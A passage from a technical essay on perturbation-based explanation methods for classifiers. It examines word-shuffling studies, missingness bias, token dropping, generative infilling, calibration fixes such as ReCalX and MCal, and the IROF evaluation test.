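Sinha and colleagues shuffled the training text instead. They pre-trained RoBERTa on sentences in which no word kept its original place, then trained and tested it on tasks with normal sentences. On average, its accuracy was only 3.3 points lower than that of a model pre-trained on normal text. They also pre-trained a version without any information about word position. The table gives the accuracy on four tasks.

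| Task | Normal pre-training | Shuffled sentences | No position information | No pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 73.6 | 68.5 | 54.8 | 53.0 |
| Do similar-looking sentences mean the same? (PAWS) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 | 56.6 |

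The model without position information got 83% on the sentiment task but did barely better on PAWS than a model without pre-training. This suggests that knowing which words appear, without their order, is enough for much of the sentiment task but almost useless for PAWS.

As with the image classifiers retrained on shuffled pictures, the small loss doesn't show how an ordinary model responds to shuffled input. Sinha and colleagues used normal sentences both to train their model on each task and to test it.

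Word order also matters more for generating text than for classifying it. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) concludes that an unordered set of tokens carries almost as much information as the ordered text. Yet GPT-2's writing quickly deteriorated when the model received the preceding words in random order. The most recent words are the most useful for predicting the next one, and shuffling often moves them far back. A shuffled text can therefore contain information that a particular model cannot use.

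### Traces of order in shuffled training

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues replied to Sinha and colleagues in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022), showing that the shuffled training hadn't removed all information about order. They took the models' internal representations of two words from a normal sentence and trained a simple classifier to predict which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the normally trained model, 72% for the one trained on shuffled sentences, and 50%, no better than guessing, for the one without position information.

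Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence before splitting them into subwords, so some order survived. The pieces of a long word stayed together in the right sequence, and the model could still learn from them that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also kept some of their original neighbouring words by chance. Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the subwords themselves and still found faint traces of order, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

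Their other criticism concerns the tasks. They compared the normal and shuffled models on harder tests, and on two of these the gap averaged 1.75 points, even smaller than on GLUE. But on a group that included yes-or-no questions, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, it averaged 8.1 points. Some of these datasets had been filtered to remove examples that a model could solve with superficial cues, which probably explains part of the difference.

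### XLNet keeps the words in place

Borisov and Kasneci cite neither these studies nor the work by Clouâtre and colleagues. For text, they support the premise with XLNet, a 2019 language model. They write that its training uses a similar permutation idea and conclude that transformers can learn from a shuffled sentence, but XLNet's training doesn't shuffle sentences.

XLNet learns by predicting the words of a sentence one at a time, in an order that varies. Given "The new design is awful", an ordinary language model predicts "new" from "The", then "design" from "The new", and so on. XLNet might instead predict "awful" first, then "design" from "awful", then "The" from both. Its input still marks "awful" as the fifth word and "design" as the third. Varying the order lets the model learn to predict a word from the words on both sides of it.

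Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) write in *XLNet* that they permute only the prediction order, "not the sequence order". They must keep the original positions because the model will see text only in its natural order when it later learns a task. They also warn that "orderless", a term used for related models, does not mean that the input itself can be shuffled.

XLNet is therefore no evidence that a model can classify "Design awful the is new" correctly. Yang and colleagues took care to preserve each word's position, which suggests that they expected position to matter. Clouâtre and colleagues' study would have been a better citation, despite its limits.

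### When order decides the answer

Ravishankar and colleagues give this example of a sentence whose meaning depends on word order: "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Here "he" is Sid, but if the names are swapped, "he" is Mark. The two sentences contain the same words, so a model that ignored order would give the same answer to both and get one wrong.

The position of a negation can matter in the same way, as in the earlier example of "not good film". The direction of a relation can too, as in "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris". Judging whether a sentence is grammatical often depends on word order by definition.

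Sentiment classification depends relatively little on word order. Borisov and Kasneci's text examples all come from a sentiment classifier, so they can't show how well RLE would work on a task where word order matters more, such as checking whether a contract obliges the buyer or the seller to pay.

Even in sentiment classification, an average over many reviews doesn't show how much word order matters for a particular one. Most positive reviews contain plenty of positive words, so a model can classify them correctly with their words in any order. But the reviews that most need explaining may be the unusual ones, where a negation or a comparison with another film reverses the meaning of a strong word.

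### Shuffled reasoning in current models

The models in these early studies were small by today's standards. Large language models handle disordered text much better, but their performance still varies a great deal by task. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected the step-by-step reasoning that three models wrote for mathematics, science and programming problems. They shuffled each model's reasoning and gave it back to that model with the original question. The model had to answer immediately, so it could not solve the problem again in writing.

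The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and model | Original reasoning | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, OLMo-3.1-32B | 78 | 78 | 78 | 1 | 0 |
| Maths, GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 91 | 62 | 3 | 4 |
| Maths, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 16 | 0 |
| Science, OLMo-3.1-32B | 58 | 56 | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 71 | 71 | 56 | 44 | 44 |
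| Science, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79 | 79 | 70 | 56 | 47 |
| Code, OLMo-3.1-32B | 56 | 46 | 0.3 | 13 | 8 |
| Code, GPT-OSS-120B | 50 | 43 | 31 | 27 | 22 |
| Code, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63 | 61 | 27 | 21 | 0 |

Two of the models did as well on mathematics with the words of the reasoning in random order as with the original reasoning. Shuffling tokens, which breaks up words and longer numbers, reduced accuracy almost to zero. This fits Clouâtre and colleagues' finding that a word's internal structure matters more than its position.

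The mathematics results are less impressive than they look because the reasoning usually contains the final answer, so the model may only have to find the right number. Hiding all the digits reduced accuracy to zero. Shuffling the words greatly reduced accuracy on code, where the answer is a working program. Chen and colleagues report that shuffling whole lines reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point across all models and all three domains, but their figures support this only for mathematics. On code, accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points.

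The effect of shuffling words also differs between models on the same task. On mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B lost 29 points, while the other two models lost almost nothing. A result for one current model therefore may not hold for another.

Smaller disturbances give mixed results too. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by only 0.6% when 5% of the words moved by up to five places. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did worse when the input was reordered, and longer inputs usually made the drop larger. Worked examples in the prompt didn't prevent it.

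### Can models put scrambled text back in order?

A model can be robust to shuffling because it ignores word order or because it can work out the original order. These explanations have different consequences for weak perturbation, and testing whether models can restore scrambled text helps distinguish them.

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters inside every word of recent news text but kept the words in order. GPT-4 removed about 95% of the errors. When it answered questions from the scrambled text, it kept 87.8% of the benefit of having the original. Weaker models, including Llama 2, did far worse.

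This is an important exception to Clouâtre and colleagues' result. Scrambling every letter destroys most character pairs, and their models would have performed badly on such text. Intact local detail helps a strong enough model but is not always necessary, which weakens the argument that a perturbation must preserve it.

Smaller models are less able to recover the meaning of scrambled words. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words and compared three Llama models' internal representations of the scrambled and original words. The final representations were nearly identical when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but their similarity fell to about 0.5 (1 is a perfect match) when all of them were. Hiding all the surrounding words made little difference, so these models seem to recognise a scrambled word mainly from its letters.

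Restoring the order of larger units is harder. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) used fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, because each has only one accepted order. It tested twelve models on all 23 wrong orders of 3,543 expressions. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31%. Reasoning usually helped, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62%. People restored between 47% and 89%, depending on the script. The models were in use between October 2025 and January 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

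The models often gave a plausible meaning even when they got the order wrong, but that meaning can be badly mistaken. One Chinese expression, literally "topple state, topple city", describes a woman of great beauty. Given the scrambled version, Qwen-3-8B explained it as the fall of a country or city.

Long sentences pose a further problem because their words can often form several different sentences. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models to restore fully shuffled English. The models exactly restored about 23% of sentences averaging 12 words, but almost none averaging 47 words, though their output for the longer sentences was still fluent. If a larger model similarly forms a fluent but different sentence when it reads a shuffled paragraph, its score may reflect a sentence that the user never wrote.

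Word order also seems to affect what happens inside current models. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far pairs of models agree on which sentences are similar. Agreement was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one model received the same words in scrambled order, about the same as for a list of words. Scrambling had little effect in the first layer and more in the middle layers, so the early layers seem to represent mainly which words are present. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that large models treat text as an unordered collection of words, though they don't show how often scrambling changes an answer.

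These results make it harder than it was in 2021 to explain why shuffling the words barely changes a model's output. An older classifier that behaved this way probably made little use of word order. A current model might restore the order, or find the answer in a single word or number, and still depend on order in a sentence like the one about Sid and Mark.

### How to check a task first

The shuffling test for image classifiers also works for text, but it needs a second set of examples because random shuffles alone can't show whether a model ignores word order or can restore it.

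1. Run the image test on about 200 typical texts, with words in place of patches and without the step for seams. Keep words whole, since shuffling tokens would break some of them up.
2. Repeat the shuffles with blocks of two, three and four words. If performance recovers once the blocks reach three words, the model probably depends on short phrases, and three-word groups would be better parts for the explanation than single words.
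3. Write about 50 pairs of texts that contain the same words but have different correct answers. Swap two names, reverse a direction or move a "not". Count the pairs in which the model gets both answers right. A model that ignores order will always score zero, because it gives both texts the same answer.
4. If the model can reason in writing, test it with and without that option. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, OLMo solved 28% of the mathematics problems without its earlier reasoning when it could write freely, but none when it had to answer at once.

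If shuffling barely changes the scores and the model fails on the pairs, it makes little use of word order, and removing words will give a more informative explanation. If it does well on the pairs despite the small change in scores, it uses order when the words alone don't determine the answer. Random shuffles would miss this, so swapping particular words and comparing the scores directly works better.

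If shuffling changes the scores a lot, rearranging can show which placements matter, but it isn't a gentler substitute for removing words.

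## When perturbed inputs are unlike the training data

LIME and SHAP calculate attributions from a model's outputs on altered inputs, which are often unlike the training data, or off-distribution. Training doesn't usually prepare a model for a photograph full of grey squares or a sentence with half its words missing. An attribution can therefore reflect the model's response to the perturbation rather than to the loss of the removed part. Several experiments show that removing parts of an input causes this problem. Borisov and Kasneci present weak perturbation as a way to avoid it, but limited evidence suggests that shuffled images are off-distribution too.

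### How covering a part can raise the score

In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) describe a network that gave an image of land taken from above a score of 0.90 for "agricultural land". When they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the score rose to 0.99. Occlusion would give that part an attribution of −0.09, as if it were evidence against "agricultural land".

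The rectangle hid some farmland and added a black shape to the picture. The difference between the two scores combines both effects, and the calculation doesn't separate them. Plenty of farmland was still visible, which explains why the score didn't fall, but not why it rose.

Black can also be direct evidence for a class. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) explains a network that classifies the hair colour of celebrities in photographs. Covering random segments with black shifted the network's predictions strongly towards black hair. In other kinds of image, black may not correspond to anything real. Klotz and colleagues point out, for example, that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image.

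*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows how this could affect a diagnosis. A vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but its prediction changed to "healthy" when other parts of the scan were blacked out and the tumour was left visible.

The name for this systematic distortion is missingness bias. A common way to measure it is to compare how often the model predicts each class on altered and on intact inputs:

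$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p_{\text{altered}}(c) \, \ln \frac{p_{\text{altered}}(c)}{p_{\text{intact}}(c)}$$

If a classifier labels half of the intact scans "tumour" but only a tenth of the altered ones, the bias is $0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.37. A bias of zero means the overall class frequencies didn't change.

This measure treats any shift as an error, but random patches sometimes cover the tumour itself, which makes "healthy" a reasonable answer. However, Sridhar and colleagues found that the skew persisted when they avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

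Because a model can recognise altered inputs, a developer can also build one that uses attributes such as race or gender but looks harmless in LIME and SHAP explanations.

### Flatworms and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the bias by blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recording how a ResNet-50's predictions changed.

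The ResNet correctly classified one photograph of a flatworm, but with some patches blacked out it predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. "Crossword puzzle" has nothing to do with the flatworm, though it is an understandable label for a picture covered in black squares.

The same thing happened across the whole set:

- With half of each image blacked out, predictions that had been spread fairly evenly over the 1,000 classes piled up in a few, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.
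- Predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches went first, so the loss of evidence probably wasn't the main cause.
- With a quarter of an image blacked out, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class.

The last result is especially bad for LIME, because its image software blanks out about half of the superpixels in a typical perturbed copy. Nearly all of LIME's data would therefore come from the range where this network's predictions had little to do with the picture.

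Jain and colleagues then tested whether LIME's explanations depended on the baseline value. They explained the same predictions with eight baseline colours, which gave 28 pairs to compare. For each pair, they measured agreement as the number of top-ranked parts the two explanations shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed only slightly more than random ones did. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches on average.

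The colour is usually arbitrary, so an explanation that changes this much with it isn't much use. LIME's explanations of the ResNet also did no better than random ones in a test that removed the highest-ranked patches.

This ResNet had only basic training, with random crops and flips. Black squares may affect a network less if it was trained on cut-up images, as many modern ones are. The results are therefore a strong warning about one common type of network but may overstate the problem for newer ones.

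### Dropping tokens instead of covering them

A convolutional network needs replacement pixels for a removed region of an image, but a vision transformer doesn't. It turns each patch of the image into a token that includes the patch's position. Its attention layers can process any number of tokens, so a user can delete the region's tokens and run the model on the rest.

Jain and colleagues tried this with ViT-S, a vision transformer similar in size to the ResNet-50 and trained with the same basic image augmentation. It kept most of its original predictions even when large parts of the image were removed, and its predicted classes stayed varied. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one, as when "sea slug" was one of the new predictions for the flatworm.

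LIME's explanations of the transformer were also identical for all eight colours, but they had to be, because dropping tokens doesn't use a colour. This shows that the method removes an arbitrary choice, but not that the explanations are accurate. The test that removed the highest-ranked patches is better evidence of accuracy, because the explanation made for the transformer clearly did better than a random one and one made for the ResNet.

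An image with half of its tokens missing is still unlike anything in the transformer's training. Jain and colleagues checked whether this mattered by retraining the transformer on such images. Its behaviour barely changed, so the missing tokens don't seem to have been a serious problem for the original transformer.

The same retraining helped the ResNet a great deal. After training on images with half of their patches blacked out, it changed its predictions much less often, and the removal test could now distinguish its LIME explanation from a random one. Training a ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four V100 graphics processors. That isn't a great expense for a company, but retraining produces a new network, and explanations of it may not apply to decisions the old one has already made.

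Dropping tokens avoids that problem because it doesn't change the trained weights. However, it requires access to the model's internals and works only for architectures that accept missing tokens. It also assumes that the model responds to an incomplete set of tokens much as it would if the missing content carried no information. Jain and colleagues' results support this assumption for ordinary photographs, but users would need to check it for other images.

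### Explanations that depend on the random seed

The ResNet really did output "crossword puzzle", so an explanation based on that output is accurate in a narrow sense. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For a given trained model, the score changed because someone replaced part of the input, since nothing else was different. Asking what the model would have done if its training data had included such inputs means asking about a different model.

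They object instead that these explanations are "socially misaligned", meaning that they communicate something other than what people expect. Most people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its training data. But the training data only weakly determine the model's output on off-distribution inputs, so that output also depends on the random seed used in training and on the model's prior, which is the set of tendencies that its designers' choices gave it before training.

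Their example is a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the user replaces the word with a mask token, which never appears in that training data. If "decent" scores 0.6 for positive and the mask scores 0.5, the word gets an attribution of +0.1. With another seed, the mask might score 0.8, and "decent" would get −0.2 even if its own score were still 0.6.

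The example is extreme because it removes the whole input. It shows that the seed can determine even the sign of an attribution, but not how often this happens in ordinary sentences when some of the words remain.

Hase and colleagues propose a remedy called Counterfactual Training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, so that altered texts become part of the training distribution. Accuracy on normal text fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, while accuracy on altered text rose by up to 22.9 points.

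Like retraining the ResNet, this produces a different model. When "The new design is awful" is cut to "The", the label is still "negative". Training on many such copies might teach a classifier to use weak cues that it would otherwise ignore, which could matter for explanations.

Hase and colleagues compared ways of removing tokens from the inputs of standard BERT and RoBERTa models, for people who can't retrain. They used the loss of accuracy as a rough measure of how unfamiliar the altered texts were. The two best methods were replacing a token with the mask token and changing the attention mask so that the model ignores the token. The second is the closest equivalent to dropping image tokens. The better of the two beat the next-best method by up to 5.5 points. Deleting tokens outright, which is close to LIME's default for text, was up to 4.7 points worse than changing the attention mask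 in one comparison.

This seems to conflict with Delaunay's finding that a mask placeholder disturbed small language models more than deletion did. The results may differ because BERT and RoBERTa process many mask tokens during pre-training, whereas a placeholder can be completely new to another model. No removal method is safe for every language model.

### Are shuffled inputs any closer to the training data?

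Borisov and Kasneci's case for weak perturbation depends on shuffled inputs being closer to the training data than inputs with parts removed, but they didn't measure how unusual either kind is.

The most direct measurements come from research on a different topic, which is how to train classifiers that can recognise unfamiliar classes. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2022), in *OOD Augmentation May Be at Odds with Open-Set Recognition*, trained a small vision transformer on unaltered images and then tested it on images altered in 11 ways. They measured how well its confidence separated altered images from originals. A score of 0.5 means that confidence can't separate them at all, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Three of the alterations are similar to the kinds of perturbation discussed here:

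| Alteration | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting out small squares | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Adding noise | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Permuting the image | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

On all three datasets, permuted images were easier to tell from originals than noisy images or images with small squares cut out. A second measure, the classifier's loss (its training error), gave the same order. On CIFAR-10, the loss was about 21 times as high on permuted images as on images with cutouts, and 2.3 times as high as on noisy ones. Azizmalayeri and Rohban rated permutation as high in distance from the original data, noise as moderate and cutouts as low.

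These results count against the claim that rearranging is gentler, but they don't settle the comparison with LIME. The cutouts were at most four squares that together covered no more than about 8% of the image, while LIME usually covers around half. The images were also very small. Because the first measure uses only the classifier's confidence, it misses any altered image that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

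*Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) uses shuffled images as negative examples, which show what the data should not look like. Shuffling worked best with a 2 by 2 grid, which is much coarser than RLE's. The paper also makes negative examples by replacing a large block of an image with the block's mean colour, which is close to what LIME does. It therefore gives no reason to think that either operation keeps an image within the normal range.

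Blanking patches creates flat areas without texture, while shuffling them keeps natural colours and textures but creates more artificial edges. In a 224-pixel image with a 6 by 6 grid, the ten internal grid lines have a total length of 2,240 pixels. A full shuffle turns nearly all of that length into seams between patches that weren't adjacent in the original image. Blacking out a random half of the patches creates edges only where a black patch touches an intact one, which is about half the total, or 1,120 pixels. Replacing a single patch creates at most about 150 pixels of seam.

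Whether seams or missing patches do more damage depends on the network. Burgert and colleagues found that seams alone did far more damage to the ResNets they tested than to ConvNeXtV2. RLE's copies can have both.

A search turned up no similar measurements for shuffled sentences. Deleting one word often leaves a normal sentence, such as "The design is awful", while shuffling five words rarely does. When half of the words are deleted, it is much less clear which method leaves more normal text. Someone could test this by comparing the probability a language model assigns to each kind of altered text, adjusted for length.

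Avoiding off-distribution inputs is therefore not a good general reason to choose weak perturbation, though it might be for a particular model if a measurement on that model supports it.

### Filling the gaps in images with generated content

A user can still remove part of an input and fill the gap with something realistic. POMELO, the method of Ademi and colleagues, takes this idea further than most by using a generative model to produce hundreds of realistic variations of the whole photograph, which may differ in hair colour, eye colour or facial structure.

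One version uses a normalizing flow, a type of generator that can convert an image into a list of numbers and back again without loss. POMELO converts the photograph into its list $z$, mixes this with a random list $z^*$, and converts the result back into an image:

$$\tilde z = (1 - \lambda)\, z + \lambda\, z^*$$

The random number $\lambda$ controls how far the copy moves from the original. A second version adds noise to the photograph, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise slightly differently each time.

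LIME's list of ones and zeros can't describe these copies, because every part of the image has changed to some extent. POMELO instead gives each segment a number from 0 to 1, with lower numbers for segments whose pixels have changed more. It then fits a linear surrogate to these numbers, much as LIME does.

Ademi and colleagues tested how realistic the perturbed copies were by measuring their distance from the training images in the features that a network calculates just before its final output. A smaller distance means a more typical image.

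| Images | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Flow copies | 398 |
| Real portraits | 413 |
| Diffusion copies | 415 |
| Segments replaced with their mean colour | 423 |
| Segments blurred | 496 |
| Segments replaced with grey | 611 |
| Unrelated photographs (CIFAR-10) | 640 |
| Segments replaced with black | 717 |

By this measure, a portrait with black segments was less like a normal portrait than a photograph of a frog or a lorry was. The generated copies were about as typical as real portraits.

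But mean colour, LIME's default, did almost as well as the generators. The portraits were only 64 by 64 pixels and had a few dozen segments, so replacing a segment with its mean colour was little more than mild pixelation. Larger segments would probably look much less natural. The mean-colour copies also produced little variety in the predictions, which gives a surrogate less to learn from. The results therefore show that the generators have a large advantage over black and grey, but little advantage in realism over LIME's default.

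The extra computing time depends on the generator. Making 1,000 copies took about 2 seconds with ordinary replacement, 5 seconds with the flow and 35 seconds with the diffusion model. A bigger obstacle for many users is that the generator must be trained on the classifier's training images or a similar collection.

POMELO also changes what the explanation means, because the generator changes features together if they usually occur together. Ademi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. The generator would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both, even if the classifier used only the hair. They consider this useful for finding accidental correlations in the data, and describe POMELO as explaining the model and the data distribution together. But highlighting both features is a serious drawback for someone who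 wants to know what the classifier itself uses. Covering the eyes alone could at least show that the prediction didn't depend on them.

### Filling the gaps in text with a language model

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to text, but with tighter control over what changes. For each copy, it chooses which words to keep and uses a large language model to fill in the rest. The kept words must stay exactly as they were, so LIME's list of ones and zeros still describes the copy. A rival method, LLiMe, lets the language model paraphrase the whole text, so it is hard to tell which change affected the score.

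Half of the copies are meant to keep the original label, and the other half are meant to move the text towards a different one. For example, "The new design is awful" might become "The old menu is awful" in the first half and "The new design is lovely" in the second.

Mihaila and colleagues' main result is that LIME-LLM outperformed LIME by 34% to 135% in ROC-AUC, the chance that a method ranks a word that people marked as important above one that they didn't. Random rankings score about 0.5. They explained a BERT classifier's predictions for 150 texts, 50 for each of three tasks. The last row of the table, which isn't from their paper, shows what LIME would score with its rankings reversed.

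| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LIME, reversed | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.745 |

LIME did far worse than chance on two of the tasks, and reversing its rankings would have beaten LIME-LLM on both. Its rankings were therefore informative but in the wrong order. A mismatch in the signs of the attributions could cause this, for example if positive numbers counted towards a different class from the one used in the evaluation. Mihaila and colleagues blame the broken sentences LIME creates by removing words, but SHAP also removes words and didn't fall below chance. LIME-LLM's gains over SHAP were 29%, 20% and 10%, which are more believable estimates of its advantage.

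The scores measure agreement with people, not with the classifier. This is a particular problem here because the copies depend partly on which words the language model treats as important. The method masks words that seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and has the language model replace them in ways that change the label. The explanation could then match human opinion because the language model does, even if the BERT classifier depends on something else. Testing the method on a classifier with a known and unnatural rule, such as one that responds only to commas, would show whether this happens.

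The choice of language model also affects the results. On the sentiment task, with the same classifier, LIME-LLM scored 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash but 0.578 with GPT-4.1. LLiMe failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the toxic texts, because safety filters probably prevented its language model from paraphrasing them.

Mihaila and colleagues use only 20 copies per text because each explanation needs a call to a language model. For a 20-word sentence, the surrogate has 21 coefficients, including the intercept, to estimate from those 20 copies, so the result depends heavily on the surrogate's penalty.

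Replacing words with plausible alternatives can disrupt a classifier more than removing them. Hase and colleagues also tested a method that averages the classifier's output over likely replacements for the missing words. Accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best removal method. Part of that loss may be legitimate, since replacing "awful" with a likely word such as "great" changes the correct answer. But this is also a problem for the explanation, because the replacements add new evidence, chosen by another model, where information should be missing.

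### Recalibrating the scores

Another repair leaves the altered inputs as they are and corrects the model's scores for them. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 70% of its predictions with a score of 0.7 are correct. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) finds that classifiers are often badly calibrated on the inputs that explanation methods create, and proposes a correction called ReCalX.

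Their main theorem shows how poor calibration distorts the apparent value of a set of parts $S$. They define its predictive power, written here as $u(S)$, as the fall in the model's average loss when it receives the parts in $S$ instead of an input in which everything has been replaced. For the usual cross-entropy loss,

$$u(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

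The first term is the bias, which measures how far the model's output for the fully replaced input is from the true class frequencies $P_Y$. The second is the information about the true class $Y$ in the model's output when $S$ is present. The third is the calibration error of that output. If the model were perfectly calibrated for every set of parts, including the empty one, only the second term would remain.

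Suppose two classes are equally common, and a model gives a completely black image a score of 0.9 for the first. Leaving one particular patch uncovered changes the scores to 0.5 each, whatever the patch contains. The second term is zero because the patch reveals nothing about the class, and the third is zero because 0.5 is correctly calibrated. The patch still has a predictive power of about 0.51, all of it from the first term, because uncovering it removes the bias of the black image.

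ReCalX corrects the scores with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs $z_k$ (its logits) by a number $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$f_k = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

A higher temperature makes the scores less extreme. Ordinary temperature scaling uses a single temperature fitted on intact inputs. ReCalX uses a separate temperature for each level of removal, such as 0–10% of the parts or 10–20%. In their main experiments, Decker and colleagues fitted these temperatures on 200 labelled examples, with ten altered copies of each example at each level.

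Ordinary temperature scaling, which is based on intact photographs, is not enough to calibrate a model on perturbed ones. For a ResNet-50 with black as the baseline value, it reduced the largest calibration error at any perturbation level from 0.418 to 0.181, while ReCalX reduced it to 0.013. For a vision transformer, ordinary scaling raised the largest error from 0.262 to 0.306, while ReCalX reduced it to 0.008.

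The effect on the explanations was smaller. Decker and colleagues measured stability by changing an image very slightly and recording how much its explanation changed. With a black baseline, ReCalX reduced the average change by 12% to 23% for LIME and by 5% to 23% for KernelSHAP across four image classifiers. The reductions were smallest for the ResNet-50, even though its largest calibration error had fallen by 97%. Poor calibration is therefore at most one of several causes of unstable explanations.

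ReCalX also helped identify important features across a dataset. In one test on electricity data, Decker and colleagues retrained a model without the three features that its explanations ranked highest. The loss rose by 33% when the ranking came from explanations with ReCalX, and by 24% when it came from the original explanations.

The theory is much weaker for individual explanations. Decker and colleagues prove a bound on how far an explanation can be from the one that a perfectly calibrated model would give:

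$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert \phi - \phi^* \rVert^2 \le 2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \ln(1/\delta)}$$

This bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. At 95% probability, its second term alone is about 4.9. The left side can never exceed 4, because the Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the bound would hold whatever those values were. The support for using ReCalX on single predictions therefore comes from the experiments.

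The method takes only a few milliseconds to run, but it needs labelled examples and access to the logits. It also assumes that one temperature suits every input with the same share of missing parts, regardless of which parts are missing.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes. If the model's top class for a masked image of a flatworm is "crossword puzzle", that is still the top class after ReCalX, but with a more suitable confidence. Decker and colleagues chose this deliberately because they want to explain the original model, not one with different predictions.

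Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, can change the order of the classes. It multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each class. Both are fitted on examples to make the model's prediction for an altered input match its prediction for the intact one, so MCal needs no true labels. In their tests on medical images, text and tables, it consistently reduced missingness bias and often did as well as retraining the model or changing its architecture.

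The method's assumption is harder to defend, because its training goal treats the prediction for the intact scan as correct even when the altered scan no longer shows the tumour. The correction may therefore remove some of the change that an explanation is meant to measure. Having few parameters limits this risk, and a two-class problem needs only six. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require about a million, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting.

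They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial problem in the model's outputs. That is plausible for their vision tests, which used a vision transformer and medical images. It seems less likely for Jain and colleagues' ResNet, because if the black squares stop information about the flatworm from reaching the final layer, correcting the outputs cannot recover it.

### Checking whether a model needs a repair

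Since every repair brings in an assumption of its own, it makes sense to find out first whether the problem is serious enough to justify one. A few checks need only the model and a sample of inputs:

1. Look at the top class for about 50 altered copies of different inputs. If the same few unrelated classes keep appearing, as "maze" and "carton" did for the ResNet, the model is responding to the perturbation.
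2. Explain each input with two baseline values, then repeat one of the explanations with a new random seed. If changing the baseline alters the top parts much more than changing the seed does, the explanation depends on an arbitrary choice.
3. When comparing the damage from blanking and shuffling, as in the earlier tests for images and text, also measure how far each kind of input is from normal ones in the model's internal features, if those are available.

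For a transformer with accessible internals, dropping tokens or changing the attention mask is the best fix to try first, because it needs neither a generator nor retraining. For other models that output logits, ReCalX takes little work if labelled examples are available, but it won't help much when the model assigns altered inputs to completely unrelated classes. In that case, a more natural baseline such as blur is worth trying before a generator. Generated content makes most sense when the user can inspect the altered copies and confirm that they change only what they should.

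## How to test which explanation is better

The usual test removes the parts that an explanation ranks highest and measures how fast the model's score falls. If those parts mattered, the score should fall faster than it does when the test removes parts at random. The only quantitative comparison between RLE and other methods used a test like this, and RLE effectively tied with LIME. Because the test relies on strong perturbation, it can't show whether an explanation is right about how the parts are arranged.

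### How IROF works

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, remove whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. The name stands for Iterative Removal of Features, and the procedure for each image is:

1. Cut the image into segments with SLIC, a superpixel algorithm. Rieger and Hansen used 300 segments.
2. Average the attributions inside each segment, and sort the segments from highest to lowest.
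3. Replace the segments one after another with the mean colour of the whole dataset, running the model each time.
4. Divide each score by the original score, plot the results against the share of segments removed, and take the area above the curve.

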